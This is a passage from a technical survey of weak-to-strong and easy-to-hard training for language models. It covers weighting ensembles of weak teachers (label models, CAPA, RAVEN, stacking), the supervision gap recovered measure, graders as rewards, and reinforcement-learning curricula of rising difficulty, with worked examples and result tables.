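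This pattern does not always hold. Agrawal and colleagues tested 15 teacher-student pairings of Pythia models on Quartz, averaging three runs for each. The teachers had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the students had up to 2.8 billion. On the random split, boosting raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points for the teachers and 1.4 for the students. On the easy-hard split, it lowered the teachers' accuracy in 14 of the 15 pairings, with an average drop of 1 point across all 15, but raised the students' accuracy by an average of 0.8 points.

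These students' gains cannot have come from their teachers choosing the right option more often. On the easy-hard split, boosting raised the share of individual answer tokens that the smallest teachers predicted correctly from about 16% to between 23% and 25%, so their students may have learned from better-formed answers. But the larger teachers' token accuracy hardly changed, so this does not explain their students' gains. Many of the smaller models also scored close to chance (50%) on Quartz, where each question has two options, so the differences are weak evidence of what would happen with competent teachers.

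Label accuracy and student accuracy can move in opposite directions, so neither is a reliable proxy for the other when deciding whether to add a teacher. With 17 bagged small teachers, for example, label accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the GPT-2-XL student's accuracy didn't change. The student had beaten a single teacher by 2.1 points but trailed the ensemble by 0.7, so its PGR went from positive to negative.

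## Choosing and weighting teachers for a particular student

Boosting weights each weak teacher according to its error rate, but in the distillation experiments a more accurate intermediate model produced a slightly worse student. The best weights may therefore depend on the student as well as on the teachers.

### The usual rules

The common ways of combining teachers rest on different assumptions:

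- **Use only the most accurate teacher.** This requires some correct labels to measure accuracy. It assumes that the most accurate teacher also produces the best student, and it discards whatever the other teachers know.
- **Give every teacher an equal vote.** This requires no correct labels, but it works well only if the teachers are about equally good and make different mistakes.
- **Weight teachers by their errors.** If the errors are unrelated, the combined labels are most accurate when each teacher's weight is inversely proportional to its mean squared error. The rule assumes that the most accurate labels produce the best student.
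- **Infer reliability from agreement.** Statistical methods called label models estimate each teacher's accuracy from how often the teachers agree, without correct labels. They usually assume that the teachers make their mistakes independently.

Agreement can reveal accuracy because accurate teachers agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones. For three teachers who answer yes-or-no questions, do better than guessing and make independent errors:

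(2a₁ − 1)² = (2s₁₂ − 1) × (2s₁₃ − 1) / (2s₂₃ − 1)

Here a₁ is the accuracy of teacher 1, and s₁₂ is the share of questions on which teachers 1 and 2 agree. If teachers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the formula gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

The result can be badly wrong if the teachers share mistakes. Suppose teacher 1 is right on 90% of questions, while teachers 2 and 3 are each right on 70% and always agree with each other. Teacher 1 then agrees with each of them on 66% of questions. The formula gives an estimated accuracy of 66% for teacher 1 and 100% for the two identical teachers.

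### Measuring how similar the errors are

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure of shared errors called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. CAPA is 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as their mistakes become more alike. If two models are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, their expected agreement is 58%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.4. Calculating CAPA requires an estimate of each model's accuracy, which usually requires some correct labels.

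The researchers applied CAPA to 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions, comparing each model with similarly accurate ones from other developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models, so agreement among teachers may become a less reliable sign of accuracy as models improve.

A student also seems to learn more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. The researchers formed 12 pairs, with teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI paper. They measured CAPA between teacher and student before this training. The correlation between CAPA and the student's improvement over its starting accuracy was −0.85.

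Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy, since a teacher much more accurate than the untrained student has more to teach it and also agrees with it less. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35. The comparison also mixes 15 tasks, some of which may be easier to improve on, so it is weaker evidence for choosing between two teachers on a single task.

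A dissimilar teacher may even supply knowledge that the student would not show after training on correct labels. On average, the students' scores rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the teachers and 86.3% for the ceiling models, which were trained on correct labels. On questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. Some of these successes may come from chance differences between training runs. But a student that could keep everything that either the teacher or the ceiling model got right would score 89.2%.

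### Learning the weights during training

In the standard experiment, the teacher labels data similar to its own training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studies teachers that label unfamiliar data, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new type of machine.

AlexNet, trained on ordinary photographs, labeled photographs altered in 19 ways, such as blur or noise. On 11 of the 19, the student did worse than AlexNet. The losses were under 2 percentage points, but the students were far below their potential. In one version of the experiment, AlexNet scored 9.6% on images with glass blur, the student 7.8% and the ceiling model 31.8%. A teacher makes many more mistakes on unfamiliar data, and some of these mistakes may follow visible patterns, such as the blur itself, that the student can easily learn.

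Teachers that do equally well on familiar data can also differ widely on unfamiliar data, so the choice of teacher matters more. The researchers' method, RAVEN, learns the weights while it trains the student:

1. Train several weak teachers from different random starting points.
2. Warm up the student with equal weights, using only the examples on which all the teachers give the same answer.
3. Bring in the remaining examples. At each step, mix the teachers' outputs according to the current weights, adjust the student to fit the mixed labels, and adjust the weights to bring those labels closer to the student's predictions. The weights stay positive and add up to 1.

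Without the warm-up, the weights could settle on whichever teacher happens to resemble the untrained student.

RAVEN gives more weight to teachers that agree with the student, which has itself learned from the teachers. It is therefore another way of inferring reliability from agreement, without measuring accuracy. In most runs, the most accurate teacher still received the highest weight. In explaining this, Jeon and colleagues assume that the combined teachers already answer much like the best one. If most teachers share a mistake, the student will probably learn it, and a teacher that avoids the mistake may lose weight.

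The table shows results under distribution shift, with one or three teachers. Image and text results are accuracy in percent, and preference results are win rates judged by GPT-4o. The image row averages three datasets: wildlife photographs, tissue slides and satellite images. "Best rival" is the best competing method in each row.

| Test | Teacher | Best rival | RAVEN | Ceiling | PGR, rival → RAVEN |
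|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 45.6 | 49.7 | 51.5 | 81.2 | 10.4 → 16.1 |
| Product reviews, Llama 8B | 68.2 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 44.8 → 74.6 |
| Product reviews, Qwen 7B | 66.3 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 32.6 → 85.9 |
| Product reviews, Qwen 14B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 75.7 | 49.8 → 53.6 |
| Medical exams, Meditron 7B | 25.7 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 27.6 | 30.5 → 42.6 |
| Medical exams, Meditron 70B | 25.7 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 36.4 | 17.5 → 19.0 |
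| Preferences, helpful to harmless | 59.8 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 40.6 → 58.9 |
| Preferences, summaries to human-like chat | 57.5 | 68.2 | 70.4 | 83.0 | 41.9 → 50.5 |

Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN outperforms the alternatives by over 30%, measured as the relative increase in PGR over the best rival. The average increase was 55% for images, 57% for text and 33% for preferences. The relative increases in accuracy or win rate were 3.7%, 1.4% and 2.7%. For images, PGR rose from 10.4% to 16.1%, but accuracy rose by only 1.8 points.

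On the text tasks, the advantage nearly disappeared for the largest students. It was 0.4 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

Most of the benefit on images came from using several teachers. Replacing one teacher with an equal vote among three raised average PGR from 1.8% to 10.4%, and adding the warm-up and learned weights raised it to 16.1%. Without distribution shift, RAVEN with three teachers scored 67.9% on ImageNet, slightly below the 68.3% from a single teacher with the auxiliary confidence loss. Learned weights are therefore most promising when the teachers are labelling unfamiliar data and may differ a lot in quality.

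RAVEN gives each teacher one weight for all examples, so it cannot send each question to a specialist. The researchers also tried separate weights for each example, but these worked less well. With the Bayesian method of Cui and colleagues, which had helped on science questions, the student did worse than its teachers in all five text tests.

### Selecting examples by agreement

Agreement can also help decide which examples to train on. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) used agreement this way to train a model that scores each step of a written argument. The arguments answered biology questions, such as whether suppressing one gene affects the activity of another.

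A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 351,000 arguments, and a majority vote among several automatic labellers decided whether each step was correct. A 32-billion-parameter model supplied three of the votes, each from a different prompt. Smaller models supplied the rest by continuing the argument from each step several times and checking how often they reached the right conclusion.

The researchers then calculated two measures of reliability for each step:

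- **Agreement on the step itself.** This is 1 minus the variance of the votes, so it is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0.75 for an even split.
- **Agreement nearby.** This is the average of the first measure over the 20 most similar steps.

The steps fall into four groups, depending on whether each of the two measures is high or low. To build a smaller training set, the researchers chose arguments that would represent the four groups about equally. In a separate test, they kept all the arguments but trained only on labels from certain groups.

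In the test, the trained model chose the best of eight arguments about a cell type missing from its training data. Training on 100,000 selected arguments gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for all 351,000. Training only on the labels with high agreement on both measures, about 62% of the total, gave about 64%.

On a different task, linking genetic variants to disease, two versions of the 100,000-argument selection scored 88.9% and 89.1%, compared with 87.4% for the full set. But when another model wrote the candidate arguments for the original task, the full set scored 70.6%, compared with 68.4% and 69.7% for the two selections. Selection cut the training set by over two-thirds but didn't consistently improve the result.

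The experiment is better evidence about noisy labels than about weak teachers, because the labellers had access to the correct final answer and the largest was eight times the size of the student. Three of the votes also came from one model, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's errors.

### Which errors reach the student

These methods are designed to find accurate labels, but in the geometric account of weak-to-strong training, a student inherits only the errors it can express. Li and Cai extend this account to several teachers and conclude that the teachers' weights should depend on the errors the student inherits.

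For example, suppose teacher A has a mean squared error of 10, of which the student inherits 1. Teacher B has an error of 4, and the student inherits all of it. If the student can represent the correct answer and the teachers' errors are unrelated, then:

student's error = (weight of A)² × 1 + (weight of B)² × 4

The table compares four ways of setting the weights.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Error of mixed labels | Student's error |
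|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate teacher only | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Weights from total errors | 0.29 | 0.71 | 2.86 | 2.12 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 1.25 |
| Weights from inherited errors | 0.80 | 0.20 | 6.56 | 0.80 |

The last row has the least accurate labels but the best student. Li and Cai prove that weights based on total errors can be arbitrarily bad relative to the best achievable result.

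The same reasoning applies to adding a teacher to an ensemble. Even if a new teacher's mistakes are very different from the others', it adds little when the student inherits the same errors from it as from them. A teacher that looks redundant may still help if the student inherits different errors from it.

The theory builds on the link between a student's gain and its misfit (its mean squared difference from the teacher) in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. If the student can represent the correct answer and finds the best fit to the weak labels, then:

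student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The result requires the student's possible functions to form a convex set, which means the average of any two is also in the set. Weighted sums of fixed features meet this condition.

One way to apply the inequality is to train one student per teacher and choose the student whose teacher's error minus misfit is smallest. A large misfit alone doesn't show that a teacher is good, because very bad labels can also produce one. The researchers tried the rule with eight teachers that predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat. It picked the best student, which had an error of 1.07 compared with 1.12 to 1.24 for the others, but it did not rank the rest perfectly. The chosen teacher was also the largest, so choosing by size would have worked just as well.

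Calculating the teacher's error requires correct labels, and if you have them, it is simpler to measure each student's error directly. It is an open question how much can be done without correct labels.

### Two worlds that look the same

Li and Cai give an example in which unlabelled data cannot settle the weights. An input has three features, u, z and v, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two teachers give these answers:

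g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v

The correct answer f is u/2 + v in the first world and −(u/2 + v) in the second. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns s₁ = 2u + z from teacher 1 and s₂ = −2u + z from teacher 2. The inputs, the teachers' answers and the trained students are the same in both worlds, so only correct labels can distinguish the two worlds.

If teacher 1 has weight w and teacher 2 has weight 1 − w, the student learns (4w − 2)u + z. In the first world, the difference from the correct answer is:

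(4w − 2)u + z − (u/2 + v) = (4w − 2.5)u + z − v

The features are independent and their squares are always 1, so the mean squared error in the first world is (4w − 2.5)² + 2, which is smallest when w = 5/8. In the second world the error is (4w − 1.5)² + 2, which is smallest when w = 3/8. The best weights are therefore (5/8, 3/8) in the first world and (3/8, 5/8) in the second.

| Model | Error in first world | Error in second world |
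|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student, weights (5/8, 3/8) | 2 | 3 |
| Student, weights (3/8, 5/8) | 3 | 2 |
| Student, equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student, correct labels | 1 | 1 |

Any method that uses no correct labels must choose weights the same way in both worlds. Equal weights do 0.25 worse than the best weights, and no such method can guarantee a smaller expected gap in both worlds.

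The example also shows why students' own scores are a better basis for comparing teachers than their gains over those teachers. In the first world, teacher 1's student does worse than its teacher, with a PGR of −0.44. Teacher 2's student improves on its teacher, with a PGR of 0.29, but has almost twice the error of teacher 1's student.

### Settling the weights with a few correct labels

If these two worlds were the only possibilities, one error-free label would tell them apart, because the correct answers always have opposite signs. More generally, with two teachers, the missing information is a single number, the average of f × (s₁ − s₂). The best weight for teacher 1 is:

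w = [average of f × (s₁ − s₂) − average of s₂ × (s₁ − s₂)] / average of (s₁ − s₂)²

In the example, s₁ − s₂ is 4u. Unlabelled data are enough to find the second average, −8, and the third, 16. The first average is 2 in the first world and −2 in the second, so w is 10/16 or 6/16, respectively. With 100 randomly chosen correct labels, the estimate of the first average has a standard error of 0.4. The resulting error in the weights adds only about 0.01 to the student's expected error.

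With m teachers, at most m − 1 numbers have to be estimated from correct labels. With n such labels, the expected loss from estimating these numbers is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n. This bound does not depend on how many features the student has, so choosing weights for a few teachers can take far fewer labels than training the student on correct answers.

Label models can reduce the requirement further. With three or more teachers, Li and Cai need only one unknown number if each teacher's errors are unrelated to what the student learns from the others. But unlabelled data cannot confirm that this condition holds.

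The theory suggests the following procedure:

1. Train a separate copy of the student on each teacher's labels.
2. Obtain correct labels for a random sample of new examples.
3. Find the weights, adding up to 1, for which the weighted average of the students' predictions comes closest to the correct labels. Statisticians call this stacking.
4. Mix the teachers' labels with these weights and train the final student on them.

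In the linear case, the final student is exactly the weighted average of the students from step 1. A small random sample can still mislead if the teachers differ mainly on rare examples, since it may contain none of those examples.

The theory covers only squared error and one linear training method that stays the same for every set of labels, so it excludes the usual classification loss and full fine-tuning.

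Li and Cai's experiments also use only synthetic data. In one of them, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some directions. They leave open whether real teachers show a similar mismatch between accuracy and value. For a fine-tuned language model, it is safer to train students on a few candidate mixtures, including equal weights and the best single teacher, and use the correct labels to compare the students directly.

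## Training on easy examples whose labels can be trusted

Chains and ensembles try to reduce the errors in labels for hard examples. Easy-to-hard generalization avoids those errors by leaving the hard examples out of training. (The easy-hard split in EnsemW2S is a mixture of the two approaches, because teachers trained on easy questions then label the hard ones.)

An experiment has four steps:

1. Rate every example for difficulty, and pick out an easy group and a hard group.
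2. Train the student on easy examples with correct labels.
3. For comparison, train a second copy of the student on the same number of hard examples with correct labels, and leave a third copy untrained.
4. Test all three copies on hard examples that none of them trained on.

### Wrong answers and wrong questions

Training on easy examples with correct labels avoids the errors in weak labels on hard examples, but the easy examples differ from the hard questions that matter.

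Suppose a student model is learning addition, where hard sums require carrying a digit and easy sums do not. A weak teacher that forgets to carry would label 27 + 45 as 62, and the student could learn the same mistake. An easy example such as 23 + 45 = 68 is labeled correctly, but adding without carrying also gives 68, so a student trained only on easy sums might never learn to carry.

If the student already knows how to add, the easy examples agree with what it knows, while some of the weak labels contradict it. Easy data should therefore work best when training only has to bring out an ability the student learned in pretraining. Collecting more of either kind of data doesn't fix its flaw, because new weak labels repeat the teacher's mistakes and new easy sums still involve no carrying.

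### Supervision gap recovered

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, introduced a measure called the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (score after easy training − score without training) / (score after hard training − score without training)

All three scores come from the hard test questions. If the untrained model scores 50%, the model trained on easy data scores 57%, and the model trained on hard data scores 60%, then the SGR is 7/10, or 0.7. An SGR of 1 means that easy data worked as well as hard data, and 0 means that easy data did not help.

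PGR measures progress from the weak teacher's score, whereas SGR measures it from the strong model's own untrained score. The difference matters when the strong model beats the teacher before any training. In the example, where the untrained strong model scores 50% and the ceiling is 60%, suppose the weak teacher scores 40%. A student that learned nothing would stay at 50%, which gives a PGR of 0.5 but an SGR of 0.

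### High recovery on school and college questions

Hase and colleagues used four datasets: ARC (school science), the science, mathematics and computing questions from MMLU, StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that combines several facts) and GSM8K (mathematics word problems). In the main experiments, they gave Llama 2 70B eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. The table gives the SGR with its 95% confidence interval.

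| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard examples | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| ARC | Expert rating of 1 | Expert rating of 3 | 0.98 ± 0.36 |
| ARC | Remembering, understanding | Analysing, evaluating | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 reasoning steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8K | 2–3 reasoning steps | 6–11 reasoning steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

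Every estimate is above 0.7, but only the ARC results by grade and by cognitive skill are at all precise. For MMLU and StrategyQA, the data do not rule out an SGR of zero at the 5% level, partly because the gap to recover was small. On MMLU as a whole, ten solved examples raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%, so a small error in any of the three scores changes the SGR a lot.

The researchers also measured difficulty by question length, answer length, and the probability that models of about 7 billion parameters gave to the correct answer. The seven measures correlated only weakly, so a question that is hard on one may be easy on another. SGR stayed high on the additional measures.

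It also stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA when the researchers fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Results on GSM8K were worse with this method.

Easy examples do more than show the model the format of the task. Hase and colleagues tested this by writing prompts with trivially simple questions in the same format. In three of four comparisons, the best prompt with real examples was significantly better than the others. They believe easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and do not claim that the examples teach it new skills. They could not check whether the models had seen the test questions during pretraining. If the models had, training on easy examples would look more effective than it is.

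### When easy data beat hard data

Hard questions usually cost more to label, and their labels contain more mistakes. Hase and colleagues tested both conditions with linear classifiers trained on Llama 2 70B's internal representations.

They first assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, so 20 hard labels would cost the same as 40 easy ones. More often than not, training on the easy examples then gave better accuracy on hard questions than training on the hard ones.

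In the other test, they gave the hard data twice the error rate of the easy data. On MMLU, training on easy data worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Error rates this high are plausible, since experts correctly answer at most about 72% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The benefit was smaller when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, SGR was 97% after training on high-school questions, 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade questions. Some of the decline may come from the change of subject, because the third- and eighth-grade questions came from ARC, which covers only science.

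### Chess puzzles and language tasks

Burns and colleagues had already got less encouraging results with chess puzzles. Each puzzle has an Elo rating, which rises when people fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. The researchers trained models on the correct moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and counted those rated above 2000 as hard.

Even models trained on puzzles rated below 800 improved on average across the whole test set, and the benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or more. But on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse, so their SGR there was no higher than zero.

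The rating is an imperfect measure of how hard each puzzle was for the models. It reflects the difficulty of the whole sequence of moves, but the models predicted only the first one. Puzzles that people find easy can also be hard for a model.

The language tasks had no difficulty ratings, so the researchers derived them from models of different sizes. They defined an example's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that, like every larger model, answered it correctly. If only the second-smallest of four models gets an example wrong, the example's difficulty is the size of the third-smallest model.

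They then trained on correct labels up to a chosen difficulty, keeping the number of examples fixed. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples, which shows that the shift in difficulty lowers accuracy even when every label is correct.

Results were better when GPT-4 rated difficulty by comparing pairs of questions. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% by this measure generalized well, but this may be because the ratings are less accurate. If some hard questions are rated as easy, the shift from training to test questions is smaller. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, for example, although the extra context can make them easier for small models.

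### Training a grader instead of a solver

In both sets of experiments, the student had to answer the hard questions itself. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) also trained a model to judge answers, on the theory that checking a solution is easier than finding one. If so, a grader trained on easy problems might recognise good solutions to hard ones.

The experiments used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The models were Llemma 7B and 34B, which were further pretrained on mathematics. The solver learned from written solutions to easy problems, and the grader learned to mark each step of such solutions as right or wrong. One version of the grader also judged the final answer.

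The grader can improve the solver's answers without any further training:

1. The solver writes many solutions to a hard problem.
2. The grader scores every step, and the product of these scores becomes the solution's weight.
3. The solutions vote for their final answers, each with its own weight.

Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two give 15, with weights of 0.7 and 0.9. The answer 12 would win a plain vote by three to two, but 15 wins the weighted vote by 1.6 to 0.6.

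Weighted voting consistently beat plain voting, and by a larger margin on the harder problems. Sun and colleagues therefore concluded that graders generalize from easy to hard better than solvers do. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34B model reached 52.5% on a test set of 500 problems from all five levels. A plain vote among 256 solutions from a solver of that size, also trained only on easy problems, reached at most 46.0%.

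The method also worked for programming. The researchers trained Code Llama 34B and a grader on introductory problems, then had the grader choose the best of 16 programs. On interview problems, the share of programs that passed every test rose from 3.3% for a single sample to 10.7%. On competition problems, it rose from 0% to 3%, but there were only 100 of those problems.

### Using the grader as a reward

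The grader can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which lets the solver practise on hard problems that have no answer key. The table gives the accuracy of 7B solvers in percent, with one attempt per problem. PPO and iterative DPO are reinforcement learning methods. Every row after the first uses correct solutions or answers for easy problems only.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
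|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions, levels 1–5 | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Written solutions, levels 1–3 | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Then PPO on easy problems, no grader | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| Then PPO on all problems, with grader | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Then iterative DPO on easy problems, with grader | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Then iterative DPO on all problems, with grader | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

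The best overall score was 34.0%, slightly higher than the 33.0% of an earlier model that had used training data from all five levels. But most of the improvement came from easy problems. The scores imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard problems means the model solved about three more of them, compared with about 23 more easy ones.

Training on hard problems did not consistently help. Iterative DPO did better with easy problems alone, and adding hard ones lowered its accuracy on hard problems below its starting level. The researchers also chose the best version of each model using a validation set that included answers to hard problems.

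These results give good support for using a grader to choose among solutions, but much weaker support for using it as a reward on hard problems.

### A finer scale of difficulty

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) argues that human difficulty ratings and coarse splits had made easy-to-hard generalization look better than it is. If people's ratings do not match what is difficult for models, the "easy" and "hard" groups overlap, and a student trained on the easy group has already seen examples as difficult as some in the hard group.

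They measured difficulty with item response theory, which exam designers use to compare questions and students. Here the "students" were language models with published results on a public leaderboard, between about 4,400 and 5,900 for each dataset. The method gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty so that the following formula fits the results as well as possible:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

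A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%.

Difficulty for models was generally only weakly correlated with difficulty for people. The strongest correlations were 0.56 with the length of the answer in MATH and 0.49 with the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, but in MATH the correlation with the number of steps was −0.08.

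The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten equal-sized bins, from easiest to hardest, then fine-tuned models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Improvements were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance. In distant bins, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before training. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, a model trained on the easiest bin improved on nearby bins, but its performance dropped from about the middle of the scale onward. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

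This contradicts the broad claim that easy data are nearly as good as hard data, but it agrees with the decline that Hase and colleagues saw when the difficulty gap was wide. Different amounts of training may explain some of the disagreement. Hase and colleagues used either prompts or QLoRA with about 12 small updates. Kordi and colleagues updated every weight over five passes through the data, or roughly 50 to 750 updates, depending on the dataset. Longer training gives a model more opportunity to specialise in easy questions and lose other abilities.

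The two studies also measured different things. Kordi and colleagues compared each student with the untrained model and left out the cases where training and test questions came from the same bin, so they have no score for the denominator of an SGR. On ARC, training on one bin rarely improved results on another, which suggests there was little left to gain. Some bins were also small. One dataset had only about 76 questions per bin, so a single score there has a standard error of up to about 6 points.

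Their criticism of Sun and colleagues is less direct, because they tested neither graders nor reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

Easy problems are especially important in reinforcement learning because a model that never reaches a correct answer gets no reward to learn from. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves a 2-step problem in about half of its attempts and a 15-step problem in about one in 200.

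In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analysed this effect in a simple task. The model sees two separate chains of points and a starting point on one of them, and has to name the end of that chain. For a simplified one-layer model, they proved that training succeeds in reasonable time if enough examples start near the end of a chain. If every example starts far from the end, the time needed grows exponentially with the chain's length.

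They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of equations and tested it on systems with a complexity of 15. Training only on systems of complexity 15 gave an accuracy of 52.9%, while training on a mixture of complexities from 1 to 10 gave 91.6%. Extending the mixture to complexity 15 raised accuracy to 96.2%, but training on only very simple systems failed. The useful easy data therefore covered a range of complexities, up to two-thirds of that in the test.

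Other recent work also finds transfer from easy to hard, with limits:

- *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents on the easier half of the tasks in several simulated environments. In WebShop, an online shopping task, this raised a 7B model's performance on the hard half by 60.1 points.
- *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that easy training helped with harder versions of the same problems for every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning best. When the problems appeared in a different representation, the benefit was close to zero or negative.
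- *Learning from Less* (2026) reports a failure on a counting task. Models trained on easy questions became good at those and failed on harder ones, while models trained on mixed difficulties did about equally well across levels.

Training on easy problems can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that it lowered pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, while training on hard problems raised it. However, long training on hard problems made the model forget easy ones. Kordi and colleagues report that Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) found that training on the hardest examples consistently beat training on the full set. These results may depend on whether the model can already solve the "hard" examples some of the time.

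### Curricula of rising difficulty

A curriculum starts with easy problems and gradually moves on to hard ones. Unlike training on easy data alone, it eventually needs correct answers to the hard problems. It is useful when those answers exist but the model fails the hard problems too often to learn from them directly.

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, divided problems into four levels: trivial, easy, medium and hard. The tasks were Blocksworld (planning how to restack blocks), Countdown (combining numbers to reach a target) and MATH. Their best-performing schedule draws problems at random, with probabilities that change during training:

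position = 3 × (share of training completed)^β

weight of a level = exp(−(position − level)² / (2σ²))

The levels are numbered from 0 (trivial) to 3 (hard), and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Training moves past the easy problems quickly when β is low. Raising σ mixes neighbouring levels more. With both at 0.5, the position after a quarter of the training is 1.5, so easy and medium problems each make up about 49% of the draws.

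The table gives the percent accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard problems. For the last schedule, it shows the range across three settings of β and σ.

| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| Hard problems only | 0.0 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| All levels mixed equally | 21.1–26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| One level after another | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
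| Slow shift from easy to hard | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Adjustable shift (β and σ) | 2.0–32.9 | 17.1–41.0 | 46.7–48.7 |

(The paper gives two different scores for the equal mixture on Blocksworld.)

Including easier problems clearly worked better than training on hard ones alone. The order of the problems had less consistent effects. When training shifted slowly from easy to hard problems, the model scored 100% on trivial and easy Blocksworld problems but 0% on hard ones, because it had spent too long on the easy levels. The adjustable schedule gave the best results, but only with the right settings, and the researchers report the best of the three settings for each task. An equal mixture is therefore a sensible baseline for any curriculum.

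Parashar and colleagues also prove that a curriculum can need fewer samples than direct training. The proof assumes that learning the hard task directly takes m times as many samples as the curriculum's final stage. In their example, m is 1.8 and all the stages together take about 1.77 times as many samples as the final one, so the curriculum saves less than 2% of the samples.

In the agent experiments, training on easy tasks and then on hard ones was usually best. On BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a small grid world, this order scored 2.0 points higher than training on easy tasks alone and 3.3 points higher than training on hard tasks alone. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) applies the idea within each problem, reformulating hard problems so that the model can learn from them and raising the difficulty as the model improves. With this method, up to 18.9% of the hard training problems became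 solvable, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

### Setting up easy-to-hard training

The definition of "easy" should depend on who supplies the labels. If people do, easy examples are those that people label reliably, even if models find some of them difficult. If a weak model does, its accuracy on a small correctly labelled sample is a better guide than school grade or question length. The weak model's confidence is easier to obtain, but Burns and colleagues found that keeping only its most confident 5% to 20% of labels helped when about 60% of all its labels were correct, and no longer helped at 70% to 80%. Easy and hard examples may also differ in subject, length or the kind of misleading feature that some 2026 stress tests add, which is worth checking.

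The safest choice is to include training examples up to the hardest level with reliable labels, since very easy data did worse in most of these experiments. A few hard test questions with correct answers are essential, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy on the hardest questions stays flat or falls, as in chess.

A solver is simpler to train than a grader and needs only one attempt per question. Training a grader is worthwhile when the solver sometimes finds the right answer but can't reliably identify it, and when there is enough compute to generate many solutions. It makes sense to try weighted voting before using the grader as a reward.

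**Student size.** Larger students did not consistently need less hard data:

| Study | Students | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks | GPT-4 family | Large students often did well with easy data; small ones got worse once the examples were too hard for them |
| Hase and colleagues, MMLU | 7B to 70B | SGR was close to 100% at every size |
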